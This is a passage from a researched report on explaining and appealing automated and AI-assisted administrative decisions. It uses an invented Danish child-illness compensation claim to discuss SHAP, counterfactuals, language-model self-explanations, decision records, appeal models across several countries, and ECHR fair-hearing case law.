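In this example, SHAP shows that income contributed more than attendance, although income has no bearing on whether a child's illness is serious. Someone has to know section 87 to see that this is a legal problem, because the number 25 alone doesn't show it. The same income would be a proper factor in calculating the payment.

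The values also depend on the reference case. If the municipality compared Parent A with another parent who earned 40,000 kroner, the estimate would rise from 60% to 80% as attendance changed. Attendance would then get all 20 points and income none, so the improper factor would disappear from the explanation even though the program had not changed. An organization that reports such values should state whom it compared the person with.

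SHAP cannot show that the result is correct either. If the school had confused the child with a classmate, SHAP would still divide the estimate among the features. If income were not one of the features, the program might use the family's postcode as a substitute. SHAP would then attribute the effect to the postcode, and a reader might not notice that income was still affecting the result.

The Dutch draft cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it.

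Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, had already identified a more basic mismatch. They sorted European rules by how much an organization must disclose: the main features behind a decision, all the features, how the features combined, or the whole model. Techniques existed for most of these, but public authorities must also give the factual and legal grounds for their decisions, which machine-learning algorithms were not designed to handle. "Attendance: 15 points" describes a feature, but Parent A needs to know why attending school four days in five means that a child does not have a serious illness.

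### Asking what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the data that would have led to a different result. Suppose the program in the example proposes a refusal whenever its estimate is above 55%. If Parent A had earned 30,000 kroner and everything else had stayed the same, the estimate would have been 50%, and the program would have proposed a grant. If the child had attended school only half the time, the estimate would have been 60%, and the program would still have proposed a refusal.

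This is easier to understand than a list of points, and the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case that giving people such information could be appropriate. It can also reveal which personal characteristics affected a decision. The Dutch draft recounts how a Finnish man asked why software had rejected his loan application and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or his mother tongue had been Swedish. The case set off a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms.

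The Finnish explanation was useful because it mentioned the features that mattered. Most decisions have several true counterfactuals, and the organization can choose which to disclose. If the program would also have proposed a grant for a child who attended one day in five, the municipality could have told Parent A only that and left out income. The explanation would have been true, but Parent A would not have learned that income affected the decision, which was the only point worth disputing.

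An organization could avoid such a selection by stating, for each item of data, what the result would have been without it. Even this can mislead if two items overlap. If a credit agency has recorded the same unpaid debt twice, removing either entry may leave the score unchanged, although removing both would raise it. The person might then conclude that the debt did not matter.

In judgements such as Parent A's, a letter stating that the municipality would have paid had the child attended less than 30% of the time would also imply a threshold that section 87 does not contain. The parent might keep the child at home to get below it. The municipality might also feel bound by the figure in later cases, although Danish law requires it to assess each child individually. A caseworker can instead describe the kind of evidence that would matter, such as signs that the child needs help through the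 night.

A counterfactual shows how the recorded facts would have to differ for the program to give a different answer. As with SHAP, someone still has to judge whether the program should have responded to those facts and whether they were true.

### Why a language model cannot vouch for itself

Language models can write the factual and legal grounds that Bibal and colleagues found missing. A model asked why it proposed "not serious" will produce a fluent answer about attendance, medicine and the meaning of section 87. The Dutch authority does not accept such an answer as an explanation of an automated decision, because a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. The draft cites a 2024 academic paper that concluded that large language models cannot explain themselves.

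The draft illustrates this with arithmetic. A model asked for the square root of 9 answers "3" and explains that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. The explanation is correct, and anyone can use it to check the answer. But it describes the number 3, not how the model arrived at it. The model might have calculated the root or reproduced an answer that appeared many times in its training data, and the explanation would be the same in both cases.

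A model generates its explanation in the same way as its other text, as a plausible continuation of what comes before. Here that includes the proposal to refuse, so the model will tend to produce grounds that fit a refusal. Those grounds may match what influenced the proposal, but the caseworker cannot tell from the text whether they do. Asking the model whether income played a part does not help, because it generates its answer in the same way.

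Changing the input and comparing the model's proposals gives better evidence. The municipality could run Parent A's file 50 times with an income of 40,000 kroner and 50 times with 30,000, changing nothing else. The repeated runs are needed because a model can give different answers to the same file. Suppose it proposes a refusal 41 times at the higher income and 22 times at the lower. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so income influenced the proposals, even if none of the 100 drafts mentions it.

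An official who signs a model's draft should therefore treat its reasons as suggestions and adopt only those that the file and the statute support. The caseworker must not write that the program proposed a refusal because of the child's attendance if the only source for this is the program's own explanation.

Without a caseworker, nobody can adopt the reasons. Danish law requires the grounds stated in the letter to be the ones that led to the decision. If a language model both decided the claim and wrote the letter, the municipality could not show that this was so, even if the letter justified the refusal well. For simple cases, it is safer to have a rule-based program decide and to use the language model only to phrase the letter. The municipality can then compare the letter with the rules and amounts in the program's record.

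### The record and the reviewer

The explanation of a hybrid decision needs sentences from two sources. The system's record should supply everything about what the program did: which documents and registers it used, their dates, what it proposed, and any forecast or calculation the caseworker relied on. Caseworkers should not write these sentences from memory, and the program should not generate them afterwards. The municipality has to save the information when the program runs, because a later version may give a different answer.

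The caseworker has to supply the sentences about judgement. These explain how the caseworker understood the legal condition, which facts influenced the decision, why the opposing evidence was not enough, and what the caseworker did with the proposal. They should come from the note the caseworker made at the time.

The program and the caseworker both have a part in establishing facts about the child. The program may have found the sentence about attendance in the school's report, but the caseworker must open the report before relying on that sentence in the letter.

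Sometimes the record and the caseworker's note do not agree. What the letter should then say depends on the disagreement:

- **They differ on a fact.** The program counted one hospital stay and the caseworker two. The caseworker has to settle this from the file before anyone writes the letter. If the program used an outdated document, the letter gives the correct fact and mentions the outdated source.
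- **They differ on the result.** The caseworker's decision counts, and so do the caseworker's grounds. The letter can mention that the program proposed something else, but it must not borrow arguments from the rejected draft.
- **They agree on the result for different reasons.** The letter gives the caseworker's reasons. It should not present the program's factors as additional grounds that the caseworker never considered.

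The last situation becomes serious if tests show that income influenced the proposal. The caseworker should then put the draft aside and judge the illness from the file, preferably with a colleague who has not seen the proposal. If the decision is still a refusal, the letter could say: "Your income partly influenced the program's proposal. Income has no bearing on whether an illness is serious, and we did not take it into account." Few municipalities would want to send this, but it is better than letting Parent A discover the influence later. Whatever the decision, the municipality must correct the program and review the other refusals it proposed.

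If the caseworker agrees with the proposal but cannot say why, there is no explanation to write yet. Asking the program for better reasons would only make the letter more convincing. The file should go back to the caseworker, or to someone else with time to read it.

### Two letters to Parent A

In both of these invented letters, the municipality refuses the claim because the illness is not serious. The first would fail:

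> We have refused your application for compensation for lost earnings under section 87 of the Child's Act because the information in your case does not meet the criteria. Our decision-support system rated your child's illness as not serious, and a caseworker reviewed and approved the result. The most important factors were school attendance and hospital history. The enclosed page explains how to appeal.

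The first sentence meets part of the duty in section 24 of the Danish Public Administration Act because it refers to the legal rule. The second discloses the program's role, which would begin an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, but a rating and an approval are not grounds. The sentence about factors meets no duty because it leaves out how often the child attends school, how long the hospital stays were, and whether either counted for or against the family. The refusal is standard text that gives no main consideration or fact. Only the last sentence fully meets a duty, since section 25 of the Act requires guidance on how to appeal.

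The second letter would pass. Its sentences are in the left-hand column of the table, in order from top to bottom.

| Sentence in the letter | Where it comes from | Duty it meets |
|---|---|---|
| "We refuse your application for compensation for lost earnings because your child's illness is not serious within the meaning of section 87 of the Child's Act." | Caseworker | Section 24: the legal rule, and the condition that the claim failed |
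| "An illness is serious if it has grave consequences in the child's daily life." | The ministry's guidance, which the caseworker applied | Section 24: how the municipality understood the condition |
| "The school reports that your child attends four days in five, and you have told us that your child needs help only with medicine in the evening." | The file, checked by the caseworker | Section 24: the relevant facts |
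| "The hospital's letter of 12 March describes two stays since January, both shorter than three days." | The file, checked by the caseworker | Section 24: the relevant facts, including one in the family's favour |
| "Your doctor expects the illness to last at least two years, and we accept that it is long-term." | The doctor's letter and the caseworker's assessment | Section 24: a main consideration, which also narrows the dispute |
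| "We gave most weight to school and to the help your child needs at home, because they show that your child can take part in ordinary life on most days." | Caseworker's note | Section 24: the main consideration that connects the facts to the condition |
| "The hospital stays disrupted your child's life, but they were too short and too few to change this." | Caseworker's note | Section 24: why the opposing evidence was not enough |
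| "Before we decided, a computer program trained on earlier cases proposed a refusal." | System's record | Not required by section 24; the program's role under Article 86, where it applies |
| "It used your application, the school's report and a hospital letter from last year, but not the letter of 12 March." | System's record | The same; it also lets the family check the data |
| "The caseworker read all the documents, including the new letter, and assessed the illness before seeing the proposal." | Caseworker's note and the times in the record | The requirement that reasons be true; the human's part in the decision |
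| "The enclosed page explains how to appeal." | Standard text | Section 25: guidance on appeal |

The passing letter is only a few sentences longer, and most of those are already in the caseworker's note. It contains no SHAP values. If Parent A asks for an explanation of the program under Article 86, the municipality can send the program's factors separately, with the reference group and any tests it has run. Including them in the reasons would suggest that the caseworker had weighed the case in percentage points.

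The sentence about the caseworker is the easiest to copy into every refusal, but it would then often be false. The municipality should include it only if the record shows that the caseworker opened the documents and wrote an assessment before the proposal appeared on screen. Anyone checking the letters cannot tell from them alone whether the sentence is true, so they need to compare a sample with the case notes.

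Even if a statute allowed fully automated refusals, they could not use this letter, because no person would have weighed the child's difficulties as it describes. If a claim failed on the age limit, the municipality could replace the sentences about weighing with the date of birth and the rule. If it failed on the seriousness of the illness, the municipality could describe the program's calculation, but the letter would lack the step from attendance to daily life that makes the refusal understandable.

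A colleague who has not seen the file can test a draft by listing what Parent A would need to send to change the result. The colleague could only guess from the failing letter, but from the passing letter they might list a record of absences the school didn't record, a description of what happens at night, or a doctor's account of what the child can't do on days they attend school.

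## Running the appeal

The letter gives Parent A the municipality's reasons for refusing the claim, and Parent A now wants someone to reconsider it. The appeal reviewer's options depend on how the municipality made the first decision. If a caseworker decided alone, the reviewer can read the caseworker's notes and ask about them. If the decision was hybrid, the reviewer also needs to know what the program proposed and how far the caseworker relied on it. If the decision was fully automated, the reviewer has nobody to ask and can rely only on what the system recorded.

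The appeal can itself be human-only, hybrid or fully automated. Legislators have often been stricter about automating appeals than about automating first decisions.

### Who may decide an appeal

Under section 53f of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automatically decide a case about an individual only if that person can seek full redress from the authority afterwards. The condition does not apply if the authority grants the claim and the decision affects nobody else. *Automated decision-making* (2024), in which the KEHA Centre, a Finnish employment agency, sets out the legal basis for its own system, treats this remedy as the human intervention that the GDPR requires. A jobseeker cannot appeal against the agency's automated statement about unemployment benefit, but can ask the employment authority to reconsider it or challenge the benefit decision that relies on it.

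At the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, an official handles every request for review. Finnish Customs automates more. Its software made about 13.4 million of the agency's 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and since January of that year the software has also been able to grant a request for review that contains a new claim or new evidence. Only an official can reject such a request or grant something different. This division is sensible because an importer who gets everything they requested has little need to talk to an official.

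Article 47 of the French data protection law forbids an authority to decide an administrative appeal solely by automated processing of personal data, even where it may automate the first decision. The ban has no exception for appeals that succeed. The Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022) contains the same ban in a version that would also have limited automated first decisions to the strict application of legal rules to facts that the authority had established and classified by other means. Parliament kept the ban but not that limit.

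The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to private companies. If an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision and bars the platform from making it solely by automated means. Staff can still use software, so the Act requires at least a hybrid appeal. The smallest companies are exempt.

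### What the appeal may change

A right to a human appeal is less useful if the reviewer has to apply the original calculation. Australians have been arguing about this in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Under a planning system due to start in mid-2026, an official sets a total budget by applying a prescribed method to an assessment of the person's needs. Critics call the resulting plans computer-generated.

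According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), the Administrative Review Tribunal's role stays the same. It takes the place of the original official and has the same powers. But it would move from examining individual supports to considering whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the method correctly. It could also arrange a new assessment, which might raise or lower the assessed needs or leave them unchanged.

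Guardian Australia's account was less reassuring. It reported that a manager told a staff briefing the tribunal would be able to send a plan back for another assessment but not alter it. *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025) reports that in December 2025 executives of the agency that runs the scheme told a Senate hearing that most participants would lose the right to appeal to an outside body over their total funding. DARU's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* records that disability organisations objected to the narrower grounds for review.

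The department and its critics disagree less than they seem to. Suppose the method converts an accurate assessment into a budget of 45,000 dollars, and the participant can prove that the necessary support costs 60,000. A tribunal with only the official's powers has to apply the same method, so it also arrives at 45,000. The tribunal's legal role has not changed, but the participant can no longer win with the argument that matters most to them, which is that the budget doesn't cover the support they need.

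A bill introduced in 2026 went further, proposing to let the agency automate discretionary decisions. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, asked Parliament to preserve full internal and external review of any automated decision that would be reviewable if a person had made it. Like the Finnish customs rules, their proposal treats favourable decisions differently, and would accept automated discretion that clearly benefits the person affected. By late August Parliament had passed the new NDIS laws, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). Participants therefore need to check the tribunal's powers in the current Act rather than the January fact sheet.

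### The nine combinations

Any model of first decision can precede any model of appeal, which gives nine combinations. Some examples in the table are rules that permit a combination but do not require it.

| First decision | Appeal | Rule, system or example | What the appeal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Human-only | A Danish caseworker refuses Parent A's claim, and the national appeals board reconsiders it | The caseworker's true grounds |
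| Human-only | Hybrid | Staff on American disability appeals have used a program called Insight to check draft decisions for errors | Attention to errors the program does not flag |
| Human-only | Fully automated | Finnish Customs may automatically grant a request that contains new evidence | A clear rule on when the evidence is enough |
| Hybrid | Human-only | Platform workers in the EU can request a review of a decision that software supported, and the platform can have a person conduct it without software | A record that separates the program's proposal from the person's assessment |
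| Hybrid | Hybrid | In Australia's new disability planning, the official and the tribunal both apply the prescribed budget method | Power to correct the assessment as well as the arithmetic |
| Hybrid | Fully automated | The same Finnish customs rule, after an official assessed part of the case and software completed it | A clear rule on when the evidence is enough |
| Fully automated | Human-only | At Traficom, an official handles requests for review | The data, the rules and the version of the program |
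| Fully automated | Hybrid | Under the Digital Services Act, platform staff must supervise decisions on complaints | Information beyond the original output |
| Fully automated | Fully automated | Finnish Customs can clear a parcel automatically and later cancel the declaration automatically at the importer's request | An official to turn to if the software cannot grant the request |

Software alone cannot reject an appeal in any of these examples. A French authority could not use any of the three combinations that end in a fully automated appeal, even to grant the appeal.

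### Four ways to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions but does not say what happens next. Contesting a decision could mean having it cancelled, so that no decision exists, or getting a different one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, describe four ways in which an organization could reach the new decision:

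1. A person decides again without any help from the algorithm.
2. A person decides again and takes into account the algorithm's assessment, the objections, or both.
3. A person checks the data and the processing, and the algorithm then decides again.
4. The algorithm decides again without human involvement.

Which of these options the GDPR allows depends on how one reads Article 22(3), which lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If the three rights must be provided together, anyone who contests a decision also gets human intervention, which rules out the last option. If people can use them separately, an organization could respond with another automated decision when someone contests a decision without asking for human intervention. Wachter and colleagues find the separate reading more sensible, because someone may want to talk to a person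 about a confusing decision without challenging it. That is a better reason to let people ask for a conversation on its own than to let an organization answer a challenge without involving anyone. An applicant can avoid the problem by asking for human intervention and contesting the decision in the same letter.

The choice also affects what happens after a second refusal. If a person makes the new decision, with or without the algorithm's help, the Article 22 safeguards do not apply to it because it is no longer based solely on automated processing. If the algorithm decides again, the safeguards apply even if a person checked the data first. An applicant whose appeal is decided by a person, which most people would consider the better appeal, therefore has fewer rights under the GDPR afterwards.

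For example, software might refuse a self-employed roofer a 10,000-euro loan for a van because of an old unpaid bill. The roofer proves that the bill belonged to someone else, but a loan officer reviews the application and refuses it again because the roofer's income is irregular. The roofer can still ask how the software reached the first refusal. But on the narrow reading of the GDPR, the lender does not have to explain the second refusal or let the roofer contest it, even though nobody had mentioned irregular income before. A fair procedure would let the roofer respond to the new ground before the officer decides. A lender could offer this voluntarily at little cost.

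After a second refusal, Parent A would still be entitled to reasons and could still appeal to the national board.

Wachter and colleagues also doubted in 2017 that the GDPR required information designed to help people contest decisions. An organization did not have to reveal which records had influenced the result most, so someone looking for a mistake might have to check tens of thousands of items. The Court of Justice has since moved away from this view, holding in *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025) that the main purpose of information about a fully automated decision is to help the person express their point of view and contest the result.

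An explanation of the first decision can help an applicant even if the appeal reviewer starts afresh and ignores the algorithm. If Parent A learns that the program used last year's hospital letter, Parent A can make sure that the reviewer has the new one. The researchers underestimate this in thinking that the explanation has little practical effect.

### An appeal that repeats the first decision

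Suppose the appeal reviewer in Parent A's case receives only the program's answer, "not serious", and a sentence saying that the information does not meet the criteria. The reviewer has full authority to reverse the refusal and plenty of time. Suppose also that 90% of the program's refusals are right. With no information about the child, the reviewer cannot tell whether this refusal is among the 10% that are wrong. Upholding it will be right nine times out of ten, so a conscientious reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible will uphold every refusal and correct none of the errors.

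The generic reason does not help the appeal reviewer, because it contains no fact to compare with the file or with what Parent A says.

Running the program again adds nothing if the data are the same. A rule-based program will produce the same answer, and a different answer from a language model shows only that its answers vary. An appeal can also add nothing if the reviewer's powers are too limited. Brennan and colleagues describe an Australian tool that sets funding for older people's care, whose results the human assessors have to accept. By March 2026, people had made 834 requests for review. Whoever handles those requests needs powers that the assessors lack, or the review will produce the same result.

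### Equality of arms

Human rights law also addresses empty reasons. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing in disputes over civil rights. Olsen and colleagues conclude from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights that Article 6 covers disputes over welfare benefits such as Parent A's, but generally not tax or immigration. A fair hearing includes equality of arms, which means that each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage.

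Their main example is *Hentrich v France* (1994). Mrs Hentrich and her husband had bought land in Strasbourg for 150,000 francs. The tax authority considered the price too low and used a power to take over the purchase by paying that price plus a supplement. It did not explain why the price was too low or what a proper price would have been, and the French courts did not require it to. The Strasbourg court found the reasons "too summary and general" for her to make a reasoned challenge.

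"The price is too low" and "the illness is not serious" are both flawed because they state conclusions that the other side can only deny.

Olsen and colleagues cite *Feldbrugge v the Netherlands* (1986) to show that Article 6 covers benefits, but the case is also relevant to how an appeal is run. The authorities had stopped a woman's sickness allowance because they considered her fit for work. The president of the appeals board rejected her case on the basis of medical experts' reports, without hearing her or letting her see the reports. The Strasbourg court found a violation. There would be much the same imbalance if an appeal reviewer read a program's assessment of a child and the parent could not see it.

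These judgments concern the proceedings that settle a dispute. They do not require a municipality's first letter to satisfy Article 6, and a proper hearing later can make up for earlier flaws. A municipality can therefore breach the Danish duty to give reasons without breaching the Convention.

A later hearing does not always reopen the facts. In *Fazia Ali v the United Kingdom* (2015), a homeless woman said she had never received a council's letter warning her what would happen if she refused a flat. A council officer reviewed the case and did not believe her. The county court could not decide afresh whether she had received the letter, but the Strasbourg court found the procedure fair as a whole. In *Tsfayo v the United Kingdom* (2006), a board that included the council's own councillors did not believe a woman's explanation for claiming a benefit late. The Strasbourg court found a violation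 in that case because no independent body could rehear her evidence. In some systems, an official inside the authority may therefore be the last person to weigh the facts.

### Whether a program can be a tribunal

Olsen and colleagues also argue that all three models could qualify as the "tribunal" that Article 6 requires if the decision were final and binding instead of advisory. In their words, "the machines would be considered the same". They add that whether a model qualifies would depend heavily on the context.

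They rely on *Benthem v the Netherlands* (1985), in which a garage owner wanted a licence for a liquid gas installation. A division of the Dutch Council of State examined the dispute but could only advise the Crown, which then decided. The Strasbourg court held that a tribunal must have the power to decide, so the advisory division was not one.

The Crown did have the power to decide, but the court held that it was not a tribunal either, because its decision was an administrative act for which a minister was responsible. *Benthem* therefore shows that a tribunal needs binding power, but that the Convention also requires independence, impartiality and the guarantees of a judicial procedure.

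A municipality's own appeal program would fail this test for the same reason as the Crown. The municipality chooses the training data, decides when to update the program and can switch it off. An independent agency could run the program instead, under a statute that made its decisions binding and let both sides submit evidence. That would remove the objection about independence, but a later ruling raises another. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), which concerned the irregular appointment of a judge, the Strasbourg court held that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges selected on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. It is hard to see how a program without any judges could meet that requirement as it stands, although the court was not considering software and a future court could distinguish the case. The Copenhagen paper, from 2019, predates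 the ruling.

Article 6 does not prevent authorities from automating first decisions or even internal appeals, as long as an applicant can eventually reach a court with human judges and adequate powers of review.

### What the file has to hold

An appeal reviewer can avoid repeating the first decision only if the authority kept enough material to examine it. For a decision to which software contributed, the file needs five things:

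- the inputs, meaning the documents and data the program used, with their dates and sources
- the version of the program and of its rules, including any threshold that turned a score into a proposal
- the output exactly as the program produced it
- the reviewer's notes, with the times at which the reviewer opened the documents and saw the proposal
- the letter that the applicant received.

On appeal, the inputs show whether the program used last year's hospital letter, the notes show whether the caseworker noticed, and the letter to Parent A shows what they have had a chance to dispute. If the decision was fully automated, the file should state that no reviewer was involved, so that nobody assumes the notes were lost.

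The version of the program is easy to overlook. Suppose the program proposes refusing Parent A's claim in May, the municipality updates the program in June, and in July the new version proposes granting the same claim. If the file identifies the May version, the municipality can find out what changed, rather than knowing only that the two results differ. If the update corrected a mistake, the municipality can then look up every other refusal that the old version proposed.

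Finland's employment services already have to keep part of this record. For at least five years after closing a case, the KEHA Centre must be able to show which rules were used to decide it automatically and at which stages an official took part. The EU's Court of Justice imposed a similar duty in *Ligue des droits humains*.

Some of the evidence concerns the program as a whole. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record, covering a system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An agency could save work by reusing the dossier in many cases. For Parent A, it might show that the program performs badly on rare illnesses, but it would contain nothing about this child. Caputo also wants the law to specify when an update changes a system enough that the agency must complete a new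 procedure before using it.

The applicant needs the file as much as the appeal reviewer does. In Denmark, section 9 of the Public Administration Act lets Parent A ask for the documents in the case, but generally not the authority's internal documents. A municipality could therefore withhold the caseworker's notes as internal, but it would do better to send them, because they are the best evidence that someone really assessed the claim.

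### How many people appeal

Even a good appeal procedure helps only those who use it. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a survey of 1,480 residents, conducted a year earlier. PPC Land reports that 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. The figure was 40% among those who rated themselves most digitally skilled, so digital skill does not seem to help. The share who believed in a nonexistent right "not to be treated by a computer" was also 37%. The respondents belonged to an online panel, and only 15% of those invited completed the survey, so the whole population may know even less.

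In the same survey, 19% of respondents said that an organization had at some point made an unfavourable decision about them that it could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organization, 5% went to the data protection authority and 39% did not complain at all. Among those who did not complain, 31% said they did not know that they could, 27% did not know where or how, and 18% saw no point. The percentages for these reasons are based on only about 110 people. Some of the decisions may not have involved software, but people who receive no explanation are unlikely to know either way.

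Those who do appeal can have a high chance of success. Medicare Advantage plans, private health insurance for older and disabled Americans, often require approval before a patient receives treatment. The health policy organization KFF reported in 2025 that insurers had fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. The figures do not separate refusals made by software from those made by people.

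Appeals may miss more mistakes than they correct, even though an insurer could present the high reversal rate as proof that they work. For every 1,000 refusals, these appeal and reversal rates mean 117 appeals, about 96 reversals and 883 refusals that nobody challenged. The 82% reversal rate can't be applied to those 883, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some win because they supply a document that was missing the first time. But even a 12% error rate among the 883 would mean about 106 mistaken refusals, more than the appeals corrected.

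To estimate how many unchallenged refusals are wrong, an authority could have experienced staff decide 100 of them again, chosen at random, without seeing the first result. If 12 were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 20%. The authority should also record why each appeal succeeded. A reversal based on new evidence may mean that the application form has the wrong questions, whereas a reversal on the same evidence means that the first decision was wrong.

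### Two appeals by Parent A

In the first version of Parent A's appeal, a program proposed the refusal, and a caseworker assessed the illness and wrote the detailed letter. People reconsider the case without software. Parent A has four weeks to complain. The complaint goes first to the municipality, which must reconsider its decision. If the municipality does not grant the claim in full, it must forward the case to Ankestyrelsen.

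Parent A focuses on the letter's statement that the child needs help only with medicine in the evening. The parent sends a diary showing that the child also wakes four times a night and needs treatment each time, and a doctor's note confirming that this is typical of the illness. Parent A adds that the child often sleeps through the afternoon after school.

A second caseworker at the municipality compares the new evidence with the file. The first caseworker's notes show that nobody asked about the nights, so the evidence fills a gap and does not contradict anything. The second caseworker concludes that the illness has grave consequences in daily life. This does not decide the claim, because the municipality must still consider whether care at home is necessary and whether Parent A is the right person to provide it. If it refuses on either ground, it has to explain the new ground, and the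 case goes to the board.

In the second version, suppose a statute allowed the municipality to refuse such claims automatically, with a right to a hybrid appeal. The program from the earlier example estimates the chance of refusal from school attendance and the parent's income, and refuses the claim if the estimate is above 55%. Here the estimate is 80%, so the program refuses the claim. The letter says only that the information does not meet the criteria.

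Parent A guesses that attendance was the problem and proves that the school's register is wrong because the child attends only half the time. An employee corrects the entry and runs the program again. The estimate falls to 60%, still above the threshold, so the employee confirms the refusal. Parent A was right about the register but still lost because the program also counted an income of 40,000 kroner against the claim. With an income of 30,000 kroner and the corrected attendance, the estimate would have been 40% and the program would have granted the claim.

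An employee with the complete file could have entered a different income, rerun the same version of the system, and found that income had changed the outcome. The employee would then have had to judge the illness without the estimate. The municipality would also have had to reopen the other refusals in which income had changed the outcome, including those of parents who never appealed.
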